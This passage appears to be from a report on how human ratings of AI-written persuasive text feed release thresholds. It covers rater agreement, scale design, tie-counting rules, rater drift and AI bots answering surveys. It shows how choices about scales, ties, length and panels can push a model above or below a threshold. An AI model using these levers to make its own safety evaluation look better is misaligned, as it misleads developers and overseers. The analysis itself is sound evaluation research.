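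Inattention doesn't explain much of this disagreement. The survey included two extra pairs in which the researchers had deliberately spoiled one argument, and 292 of 310 people chose the better argument both times. The researchers excluded the other 18. The remaining participants could recognise a bad argument but disagreed about which of two competent ones was better.

Raters with legal training also agreed little. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave two law graduates 180 pairs of model-written arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and asked which argument would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.116. Suttle and Lillis had deliberately made the task hard by choosing cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. The graduates also had to predict what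 would persuade someone else, much as OpenAI's evaluators had to judge replies aimed at another person.

Measured agreement is even lower for persuasive images. For *PVP* (2025), people scored how well images supported messages such as "Do not swim in deep water", and the average Fleiss' kappa was −0.027. This statistic treats every score on the scale as a separate category, so it counts even adjacent scores as disagreement. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.151 for the same kind of ratings, using the original scores from 0 to 10. Alpha rose to 0.292 when the researchers converted each person's scores into yes-or-no votes, and to 0.500 when they then discarded every image on which fewer than 75% of the votes agreed. The first step may remove differences in how people use the scale. The second raises agreement by removing the images people disagreed about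 most, so the final figure alone would make people's judgements seem much more alike than they are.

### Why agreement is sometimes higher

Raters agreed much more in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, with an alpha of 0.61 across 2,697 pairs of short texts.

Raters probably agreed as much as they did partly because the question was about style. They could point to exaggeration or emotive words without guessing how anyone would react.

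Selection and training also affected agreement. For the pairs of short texts, the researchers recruited people with degrees in the arts or humanities and gave them four practice examples. They replaced 15.9% of the annotations because a rater failed the checks or two raters' kappa on a batch was 0.2 or lower. Some of those raters were no doubt careless, but the rule would also have removed ratings by attentive people with unusual judgement, so the alpha of 0.61 is partly a result of the selection.

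Agreement can depend more on who the raters are than on their instructions. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, although the task and guidelines stayed the same. The researchers attribute most of that range to who rated each batch, not to the texts. A developer could therefore report good or poor agreement depending on whom it hired.

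How much the two texts differ may be the most important factor for release decisions. Each of the 2,697 pairs contained an original text and a version that a language model had rewritten to be more or less persuasive, so raters usually had a difference to find. They agreed more when the model had toned the text down than when it had tried to strengthen it. When the model was told to strengthen texts from ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI used, the majority of raters chose the rewritten version no more often than expected by chance. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how people judge long answers from research tools, likewise found that raters agreed most when they compared the two most dissimilar systems.

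Bamberger and colleagues did not find this pattern. They sorted their pairs by how far apart a language model had ranked the two arguments, and people agreed on 58.4% of judgements for the closest pairs, 51.5% for the middle group and 58.3% for the most distant. The model's rankings may not have matched the differences people could see. Even so, a developer deciding on a release usually has to compare a new model's texts with those of a slightly older model or capable human writers. These texts will be close in quality, so low agreement is more likely.

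### Error or a real difference between audiences

Researchers on argument quality have dealt with the same problem for at least a decade. In 2016 Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published about 16,000 pairs of arguments from online debates, after five crowd workers had judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. They combined the judgements into a single verdict, as most later researchers have done, but also released the individual ones. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets of rated arguments and finds individual judgements in only 24. It cites a 2019 IBM collection as an example of one without them. It found no information about who the raters were in 45 datasets, and only eight recorded the raters' own position on the topic.

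In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe two ways of thinking about disagreement among raters. On the older view, each text has one true score, which raters estimate imperfectly. They disagree because the task is confusing or because some of them are inexperienced or inattentive. The remedy is to give better instructions, select raters more strictly and average their scores.

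Perspectivism, the newer view, holds that reasonable people who understand the task can give different answers, and that their differences are informative. If the average rating is treated as the truth, anyone far from it is statistically biased, even though that person may know more about the subject than all the other raters. Romberg and colleagues object in particular to dropping raters because they differ from their peers, a practice they found in three datasets.

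There is some evidence for both views. Suttle and Lillis asked two research assistants to count the separate points in 50 legal arguments, and the assistants reached the same number only once. One of them had a broader idea of what counts as a point. Their disagreement came from a fault in the instructions, so it isn't evidence of how different audiences respond to law.

Other disagreements are harder to explain as mistakes. Romberg and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 304 arguments from online debates. Alpha for effectiveness was 0.314 among experts, 0.208 among students and 0.107 among crowd workers. The experts had written the rating criteria, so they can hardly have misunderstood them. When the researchers pooled the experts with the students, alpha fell to 0.098, lower than in either group. If the students had differed from the experts only in being less careful, the pooled figure should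 have fallen between the two. The groups must have differed systematically, though the difference could have been in strictness, taste or both.

*PVP* also suggests that some disagreement between raters comes from their differing values rather than carelessness. People agreed more about messages that appeal to safety, such as warnings against deep water or dangerous countries, than about ones that depend on personal values, such as advice to save on food. Carelessness would presumably have affected both kinds equally.

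*ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in persuasive comments, found that its raters fell into groups. Seven trained students marked which comments contained a story, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.40. When the researchers sorted the students into two groups by how well they agreed with each other, kappa rose to 0.50 in one and 0.61 in the other. Sorting this way raises agreement within the groups somewhat even if they reflect no real difference. But the students also stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient throughout the data, which random error wouldn't produce.

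It is less clear that such groups divide by familiar traits like age or politics. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of hate speech in which gender and education predicted people's ratings poorly. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, men and women ranked the 22 debaters in nearly the same order, as did left-leaning and centrist raters. But that study could easily have missed political differences, because the speakers in each pair took the same side, so a rater who was moved only by left-wing arguments could not show it.

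A tester can partly separate noise from differences in standards by showing raters the same pair again a few days later. If raters contradict themselves, their disagreement with each other is probably mostly noise. If each repeats the same choice, they differ in their standards. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, such as the spoiled arguments in the plastics survey. Testers can use these to identify careless raters without penalising unusual opinions.

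### What an average hides

The distinction matters for safety because a propagandist doesn't need to persuade everyone. Suppose 100 people rate two messages from 1 to 5, and assume that the ratings match the messages' real effects. The first message makes a general case against the government, and everybody gives it a 3. The second claims that ministers are secretly planning to cut pensions. The 20 pensioners on the panel give it a 5, and the other 80 give it a 2.

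The pension message averages 2.6, so it looks like the weaker of the two. If the human baseline consists of texts that everybody rates 3, the message's probability of superiority is 20% overall but 100% among pensioners. Someone who can target pensioners needn't care that other people find the message unconvincing, and a panel of students would have missed this danger.

Agreement statistics would hint at the sharp division over the second message, but they wouldn't show which raters it persuaded. To find that out, a tester has to record who the raters are and report results by group. This costs more because it takes more raters, since each group needs enough of them to produce a reliable average.

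### How many raters are enough?

Averaging does work well against errors that differ from one rater to the next. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how much it helps. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A share r of the variation in single scores comes from the texts, and the remaining 1 − r comes from raters and chance. Averaging the scores of k independent raters divides the second part by k and leaves the first unchanged. The texts' share of the variation in the averaged scores is therefore r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges into the formula.

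| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 8 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, five raters together have a reliability of 0.68 and eight have 0.77. If alpha approximates single-rater reliability, the plastics arguments belong in the top row, where a tester would need about 30 people per comparison to reach 0.8.

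Similarly low single-rater reliability is common in other fields that rely on impressions. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.138 for one person's rating of how safe a street looks, so reaching 0.8 would take about 25 ratings per photograph. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), people rated how far political texts relied on evidence or on intuition. The single-rater ICCs were 0.14 and 0.16. Averaging raised them to 0.62 and 0.65, which is the gain the formula gives for about ten ratings per text.

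The formula gives optimistic results if raters' errors are related. A person who is strict about one text will probably be strict about the next, and if the same few people rate everything, their habits don't cancel out. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) allowed for such habits in two sets of ratings unrelated to persuasion, the ideal number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one and from 9 to 20 in the other.

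### Stable rankings and shared biases

A developer mostly wants a score for a whole model, which can be fairly precise even when the scores for single texts are not. Robinson and colleagues collected 42 judgements for every pairing of debaters, and each debater met 21 others, giving 882 judgements per debater. If these were independent, the standard error of a debater's share of wins would be about 1.7 percentage points. The real figure is somewhat higher because seven people judged the same excerpts, but a ten-point difference between two debaters would still be clear.

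The rankings were stable across groups of raters. Robinson and colleagues compared each group's ranking with the overall ranking, and alpha was 0.99 for left-leaning raters, 0.92 for right-leaning raters and 0.78 for the 58 people over 70. These figures are slightly inflated because each group's judgements also counted towards the overall ranking, and left-leaning raters supplied almost half of all judgements. Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning raters directly would have been a stricter test.

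Small panels can agree on the best model but disagree about the rest. The two law graduates both ranked GPT-5.1 first, with win rates of 66% and 59%. But one ranked Gemini 3 Pro last by a wide margin, at 33%, while the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 last and Gemini 3 Pro roughly level with GPT-4o. In a larger study, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared synthetic voices in Indian languages, the ranking became stable only after 100 to 200 raters, and small differences between neighbouring systems were still uncertain.

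Ratings can support findings about groups of texts even when raters disagree about individual ones. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), raters agreed little on individual pairs, with an alpha as low as 0.09, but their combined choices confirmed that language models tended to write more warmly to women and more practically to men.

Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share, such as a taste for polished prose, however large the panel. A shared taste leads the raters to favour the same texts, which raises r, the correlation between raters used in the Spearman-Brown formula.

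Raters may agree because they share a bias, and the debates that Robinson and colleagues studied may be an example. Raters placed all nine versions of the language models above all 13 students. When the researchers ranked the debaters by who won under formal rules of argument, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. Every group of raters, whatever its age, sex or politics, differed from this second ranking in broadly the same way, as one would expect if they were all rewarding fluency. The formal ranking is a weak standard, because the models themselves judged whether they had conceded, and winning a debate under formal rules isn't the same as changing someone's mind. But if the raters did share a weakness for fluent text, hiring more of them would only have produced the same ranking with a smaller margin of error.

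## How does the design of the rating scale change the result?

Changing the raters' task might reduce their shared biases. People can rank the same texts differently if they compare them in pairs instead of scoring each one, or if they predict a text's effect on the public instead of on themselves. Changing the scale or the rules for counting ratings can also put a model past a release threshold, even if no rater's opinion of its texts changes.

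### Scoring one text at a time

On a labelled scale, a rater picks one of a few points, which might run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that a text is convincing. OpenAI used such a scale, a 1-to-5 rubric, for ChangeMyView. In *Can I Influence You?*, Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019) collected 60 rating items from 15 papers, with scales of five to nine points. Only two of the papers reported how the researchers had built or checked their scale.

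Labels on a rating scale give each point a meaning that doesn't depend on the other texts in the test, but even a single rater may not interpret them the same way twice. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers rate how positive or negative English words and short phrases were. When workers rated the same term twice on a 9-point scale, they gave it a different score 37% of the time, and those scores differed by 1.27 points on average. Whole arguments are presumably harder to score than single words.

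A slider, often from 0 to 100, lets raters record smaller differences and produces few ties. Some of that precision may not be real, since hardly anyone could explain why one text deserves 63 and another 66. Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that a very fine scale may overwhelm raters and make them less consistent. If most people stick to multiples of ten, the slider is in effect an 11-point scale, like the 0-to-10 scale in *PVP*.

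With either format, a tester ranks models by their average scores. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though many raters may be much more reluctant to give the top grade. The probability of superiority doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which of two texts scored higher.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed rubric makes scores more consistent, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote documents for each task at three levels of quality. For some tasks, the lawyers scored the documents against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For others, they chose the better of two documents.

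Choices between two documents favoured the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. When Yang and colleagues combined the judgements on each task into a ranking, its correlation with the intended ranking averaged 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Choosing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring. When two documents were compared on a single rubric criterion, they tied about three-quarters of the time.

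The gap between the two correlations is less dramatic than it looks, because only three levels were ranked, and swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from those the researchers varied. A short rubric written specifically for persuasion could do better. A rubric at least records why a text scored well, which an outside auditor of a release decision would want to know.

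### Choosing between texts

Raters may also agree more when they choose between two items than when they score each one. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings in both ways. Agreement was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means that all the experts produced the same ranking. Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once on each quality, which would favour the choices. However, choices still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

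If raters only choose the more persuasive of two texts, a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* introduced the Persuasive-Pairs dataset, whose raters also marked how much more persuasive the chosen text was. The researchers converted the answers to scores from 1 (marginally more persuasive) to 3 (heavily more), with a minus sign if the rater preferred the other text. They offered no neutral answer because they wanted raters to reveal even a faint leaning. The drawback is that an average score near zero can mean either that everyone found the texts almost equal or that half the raters strongly preferred one and half the other.

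In best-worst scaling, raters see several texts, usually four, and pick the most and least persuasive. If a rater shown A, B, C and D picks B as best and D as worst, the tester knows that B beats the other three and that A and C both beat D. These two choices give five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of A and C unknown. A text's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. A text that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best three times and worst once scores 37.5% − 12.5% = 25%.

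Kiritchenko and Mohammad found best-worst choices more reliable than ratings on a 9-point scale. They split the judgements at random into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. With ten judgements per term in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices needed only three judgements per term to reach 0.95. But the raters in this study were reading single words and short phrases. A rater comparing four 300-word arguments may have partly forgotten the first by the end of the fourth.

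### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest way to turn choices into a ranking is to compare win rates, but a model can have a high win rate because it faced weak opponents. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that allows for this. It gives each competitor a strength, and the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

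Suppose three language models have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The first should beat the second in 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67% of comparisons and the third in 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%. In practice the tester knows only the results, so a computer searches for the strengths that make those results most likely. Beating a strong opponent raises a competitor's estimated strength more than beating a weak one. Robinson and colleagues used this method to rank their 22 debaters, writing each strength as e^θ, where θ (theta) can be any number, positive or negative.

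If three competitors had strengths of 4, 2 and 1, doubling all three strengths would leave every predicted win rate the same. The strengths therefore show only how the competitors compare with each other. A generation of models could become far more persuasive without any change in their win rates against one another. Best-worst scores have the same limitation, because they average zero across a set of texts that appear equally often, however good the texts are.

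Win rates also change with the list of opponents. In the example, the strongest model wins 73% of its comparisons on average. If the tester adds a fourth model with a strength of 0.5, the strongest model wins 89% of its comparisons with that model, and its average rises to 79%. A rule that blocks the release of models above 75% would now block the strongest model, although its texts are the same.

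The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single order exists. Raters might prefer A's sarcasm to B's statistics, B's statistics to C's anecdotes, and C's anecdotes to A's sarcasm, and no set of strengths can represent those preferences. Other methods have weaknesses too. Habernal and Gurevych fed their single verdict on each pair of online arguments to PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. According to *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), an early error in such a chain of steps carries through to the final scores.

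Zhao and colleagues combined choices with ratings to get a scale with fixed points. They used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors to convert the ranking from the choices into scores from 1 to 5. Two ways of calculating the scores gave nearly identical results with the anchors but considerably different results without them. A developer could include a few articles written by people, with well-established ratings, in every test, though the scale would still depend on who rated those articles.

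### How ties change the score

The way a tester counts ties matters more on some scales than on others. Take these invented results.

| Score | Share of human texts | Share of model texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 30% |

When one text of each kind is drawn at random, the model's text is rated higher 67.5% of the time and ties another 21%. The probability of superiority is 67.5% if ties count as losses, 78% if each counts as half a win, and about 85% (67.5 ÷ 79) if ties are excluded.

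The number of points on the scale also affects the result, because a scale with fewer points produces more ties. The table below shows the results for the same texts on a three-point scale, which merges 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and on a two-point scale, which records only whether a rater found the text persuasive (4 or 5).

| Scale | Ties count as losses | Ties count as half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
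| Five points | 67.5% | 78.0% | 85.4% |
| Three points | 59.5% | 75.1% | 86.5% |
| Two points | 52.5% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

The raters' opinions are the same in all nine cells, but the result ranges from barely better than the human writers to far better. If a tester can't leave ties out, counting each as half makes the result least sensitive to the scale. A threshold means little unless the developer also publishes the rule for ties and the number of points on the scale.

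Some side-by-side tests also allow ties. Robinson and colleagues counted a drawn debate as half a win for each debater. They also let crowd workers answer that two speakers were equally persuasive, but describe adding up only the votes for one speaker or the other, which would leave out the ties.

### Persuasive to whom?

People give different answers to "Is this persuasive?", "Would it persuade you?" and "Would it persuade others?" Thomas and colleagues had 92 people rate messages about healthy eating on 30 items, then used a statistical analysis to group the items that people answered in similar ways. The first group covered the rater's own response, with items such as "This message causes me to make some changes in my behavior." The second covered the quality of the message, such as its accuracy and trustworthiness, and the third covered its potential to influence other users. A high score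 on one group therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

If a question doesn't specify an audience, raters supply their own. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, studied 155 students and 100 members of the public and found that most thought of more than one person or group while judging a message. The audience they imagined varied with the message and the rater, and the more people or groups they thought of, the higher their scores. Two raters who disagree about a text may therefore be picturing different readers, and a text may score well simply because it brings many kinds of reader to mind.

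Dillard and Ha (2016), in *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, examined how much average ratings depend on whom the question asks about. They showed 195 people messages recommending colorectal cancer screening, which were meant for people over 50. Younger people gave lower ratings than the target audience did. Ratings were lowest when people judged the effect on themselves, higher for the effect on people over 50, and highest for the effect on people in general. When people rated the effect on themselves, the average was 1.89 among those aged 50 and over, 1.93 among those aged 35 to 49, and 1.36 among those aged 18 to 34. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that raters needn't belong to the target audience if they are fairly similar to it.

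Comparing a model's ratings with ratings of human texts on the same question removes much of this shift, unless raters answer so generously that many of the human texts get the top grade, because no model can score higher than that.

Communication researchers have repeatedly found that people expect the media to influence others more than themselves, particularly when a message seems harmful. In a safety test, a rater may therefore be sure that a piece of disinformation wouldn't work on them but would work on their neighbours. Neither judgement is obviously the right one to use, because people may underestimate their own gullibility or overestimate everyone else's.

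Rating scales also differ in whether people judge the message or its effects. Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, recruited 719 American smokers and put messages on their cigarette packs for three weeks. Some messages were about poisonous chemicals in smoke, and the rest, for comparison, were about litter. The smokers then rated the messages. Six items were about the message itself, such as whether it was powerful, informative or convincing. Three were about its effect on the rater, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke."

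Among the 703 smokers in the analysis, ratings of a message and ratings of its effect on the smoker had a correlation of 0.82, so people who thought well of a message usually also reported an effect. When Baig and colleagues separated what was unique to each kind of rating, favourable views of the message were associated with paying attention to it, while reported effects were associated with intending to quit, putting out cigarettes early and attempting to quit. The smokers answered everything in one survey, so those who had already tried to quit may have credited the message afterwards. A tester who asks only whether a text is convincing may mostly learn whether it holds attention, though whether any wording of the rating question predicts real persuasion is a separate issue.

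### Length, polish and order

Longer texts tend to get better ratings. *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge* (Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky, 2017) showed that length alone partly predicts which arguments people will call convincing. In Persuasive-Pairs, the difference in length between two texts had a correlation of 0.388 with the human scores, even though the researchers had told the language models to keep the length similar. Length therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in how the pairs rank. The predictions of a model trained on the human judgements had a correlation of 0.845 with the scores, so raters were responding to much more than length.

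A correlation between length and ratings doesn't prove that raters reward length for its own sake, because a longer text may contain better evidence. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using pairs of legal documents in which the better one was usually longer. They regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the better documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. If anything similar holds for persuasion, a developer could change a model's win rate considerably just by asking for shorter answers. Limiting all texts to the same length removes the advantage of length, but also hides any persuasive power that comes from giving more evidence.

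The effect of polished writing on ratings is harder to control. Robinson and colleagues asked raters to judge from four consecutive turns of a debate which speaker "presented the more persuasive arguments", and the raters placed every language model above every student. The gap between the raters' ranking and the ranking under formal rules of argument was wider for the more elaborate systems, which wrote several candidate sentences and selected the most persuasive ones. Raters can easily notice fluent writing in a short excerpt, but they have little opportunity to notice when a speaker loses track of the argument.

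The order in which texts appear can affect both paired comparisons and individual scores. If undecided raters tend to pick the text on the left, giving it 55% of the votes when two texts are equally good, a model whose texts always appear on the left will seem better than an equally good model. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this advantage. Order also matters when raters score texts one at a time because, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out, they must still place each item sensibly in relation to others. An ordinary article may well get a 3 after a dull one and a 2 after a brilliant one, so testers should shuffle the texts separately for each rater.

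### Telling raters that an AI wrote the text

Raters may mark a text down if they know a machine wrote it. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) reports that naming the source had a small effect on ratings and no significant effect on how the messages ranked. People slightly preferred human messages when they knew the source, but rated the AI's messages as equally good or better when they didn't.

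In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy, written by GPT-4o, and attributed it to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. The label made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, whether they would share it, or how far their views changed.

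Even a small penalty can matter near a threshold, because it lowers only the model's ratings. In the five-point example above, if knowing the source made raters take one point off every tenth model text, the probability of superiority would fall from 78% to 75.5%. Concealing the source helps, but raters still guess. When Gallegos and colleagues didn't tell people who had written a message, 31% believed an AI had written it and 39% believed a human had.

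Knowing a text's purpose may affect readers more than knowing who wrote it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its aim of persuading them, and these people rated the conversation as more manipulative. People asked to rate a text's persuasiveness already know that it is meant to persuade, so they may read more critically than a propagandist's real audience would, and their scores could understate the danger.

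## Do ratings keep the same meaning over time and across panels?

A developer that applies one threshold to a series of models needs a score of 4 to mean the same thing each time. That meaning can change even if the question and the scale stay the same. Individual raters may grow stricter or more lenient, or the developer may hire different ones. People may come to like AI prose more or less as they read more of it. The texts that the model's writing is compared with may also change.

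| What changes | Evidence from persuasion ratings | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters' strictness | Indirect: raters differ in strictness | Studies of exam marking that followed raters over time |
| The panel | Direct: experts, students, crowd workers and age groups rate differently | Language and writing exams |
| Taste for AI prose | Indirect: some raters mark a text down slightly if they know its source | Mostly inference |
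| Comparison texts | Direct: OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o it compared models with | None needed, since the score depends on them by definition |

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished drift in how raters apply the criteria within a marking session from differences between sessions. Differences between sessions matter more to a developer, because each new model is usually rated in its own session.

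### How a small shift can change a decision

Suppose a developer has people rate human-written texts in January and keeps the scores as a baseline. In June, raters score only a new model's texts. By January's standards, the model would have a 95% probability of superiority, but the raters have become 0.3 standard deviations stricter. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.8 points, this shift is about a quarter of a point on a 1-to-5 scale.

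To calculate the effect, assume that the scores of the human texts and of the model's texts each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. The result then depends only on d, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations:

probability of superiority = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula divides by √2 because both the human text and the model's text vary. A score of 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.33 standard deviations. The stricter raters reduce the gap to 2.03, which lowers the score to about 92%. With a threshold of 95%, the developer would release a model that it should have held back.

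| Score by January's standards | Raters 0.1 SD stricter | 0.3 SD stricter | 0.5 SD stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 68.7% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| 95% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 90.2% |

These figures are approximate because ratings, which are whole numbers capped at 5, don't exactly follow a bell curve. If the same raters had also scored the human texts in June, the model would still have scored 95%.

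Persuasion ratings do shift by this much. On ChangeMyView, o1-mini's score rose from 69.5% to at least 80% within three months, and the rise is unexplained. On the same assumptions, it is almost half a standard deviation.

### Drift among exam markers

Exam boards have a strong reason to study drift, because a pupil may lose a university place if a marker is unusually strict on the day they read the pupil's essay. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), a report for England's exams regulator, reviews much of this research. In one of the studies, Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters through seven days of marking the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils, and estimated each rater's strictness for each day. Ten of the raters changed significantly over the period. Nine of them became stricter and only one more lenient, so averaging scores across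 raters would not remove the shift.

Other studies found a weaker overall trend or none. In a 2002 study, 78 raters who marked English tests over several weeks also became stricter on average, but only slightly. Leckie and Baird (2011) found that markers of England's national curriculum tests became neither stricter nor more lenient overall, although individual markers varied a good deal from one occasion to another.

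Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American pupils take for university credit. As Baird and colleagues describe it, 101 raters marked 28 essays used to check their marking during their work. A small proportion became significantly stricter or more lenient, usually at a single check rather than in a steady trend. Some became more or less accurate, and others changed how they used particular points on the scale. This last change could easily affect a persuasion test, because if raters become reluctant to give a 5, a very persuasive model's score falls more than an average model's.

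Baird and colleagues also analysed three years of marking in geography and psychology exams taken by English pupils aged about 17. They found no sign of drift while marking was under way. But a psychology marker's strictness in one year did not significantly predict that marker's strictness the next, and in geography the correlation between years was only moderate.

These changes often have little effect on final results. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Inc., reports that the company's essay scorers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a pupil's score by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company is reporting on its own field, and part of each test may not have needed human judgement, which would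 dilute the effect. Still, the result suggests that a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would be large for a whole panel of trained exam markers.

Persuasion raters may well drift more than exam markers, who have detailed criteria and supervisors who check their work. Someone who rates political messages online may have had only a paragraph of instructions.

### When the raters are different people

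Developers that recruit raters online may get mostly new people each time. If so, differences between panels matter more than changes in individual raters. Groups of raters can differ greatly, as Romberg and colleagues found with experts and students.

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. It found that individual raters were not stable enough to predict easily, and that past data on raters became less useful as the group's membership changed. A panel can also change in ways other than its membership. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* followed Finland's national language tests for a decade, during which the organisers changed the lead examiner and how raters worked and trained (on site or remotely).

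Raters from different countries can use the same scale differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of a scale more often than North American students, and that students in the United States chose the ends most often. The differences were small and seldom altered comparisons between averages, but they could matter more for a score that counts how many texts get the top rating. Asking raters to choose between two texts avoids this problem. Raters in different countries may still prefer different arguments, even if each argument changes as many minds in one country as in another.

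People on paid panels who rate texts every week have probably read more AI prose than the public has, and those paid per task have a reason to hurry. Careless ratings pull the probability of superiority towards 50%, so a panel with many hurried raters would make a highly persuasive model look safer than it is.

Some participants may not be doing the rating themselves. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on an online platform that supplies research participants, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Clicking a number from 1 to 5 takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so presumably fewer people use AI for ratings. But a program that completes the entire survey would supply ratings too. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one and reported in 2025 that it passed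 99.8% of standard attention checks, so testers can no longer assume that an answer that passes these checks came from a person.

A growing share of AI respondents can look like a change in human opinion. Suppose people give a model's texts an average of 3.5, while AI respondents give them 4.5 and score human texts just as people do. If AI respondents supply a fifth of the ratings, the model's average rises to 3.7, which is a quarter of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 0.8. Scoring the human texts again in the same round wouldn't correct this, because the AI respondents rate only the model's texts higher than people do.

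### Changing taste and changing comparisons

Readers' opinion of AI prose may change as they learn to recognise it. A neat three-part argument that impressed a reader in 2023 may strike the same reader in 2026 as something a chatbot wrote. The evidence for such a change in persuasion ratings is indirect, and comes mainly from the slightly lower ratings that people sometimes give texts labelled as AI-written. Familiarity could also raise ratings, if people come to see chatbots' style as the standard for good writing.

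A tester should correct scores for changes in raters' strictness, but not necessarily for changes in their taste. Raters who have become harsher about everything will give lower scores to texts that are as dangerous as before. But if the public has become suspicious of AI prose, texts in that style may really persuade fewer people, and a correction would hide this. Even then, a lower score shouldn't reassure the developer much, because a propagandist can ask the model to write more plainly.

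Developers face a similar choice about whether to keep or replace the comparison texts. Keeping the same human texts for years gives a stable baseline, but an argument about the 2024 American election will seem dated to raters in 2026 and make a new model look better. Replacing the texts avoids this but changes what the threshold means. Replies collected from a public forum today may also contain AI writing, so a new "human" baseline could partly reflect the persuasiveness of older models. The change in the threshold's meaning is more obvious when the comparison is a model, as when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the opponent in its side-by-side test.

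### Separating the text from the rater

When different people rate different texts, a low average can mean that the texts are weak or that the raters are strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, estimates both at once. A version for persuasion ratings is:

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = Q − S − F

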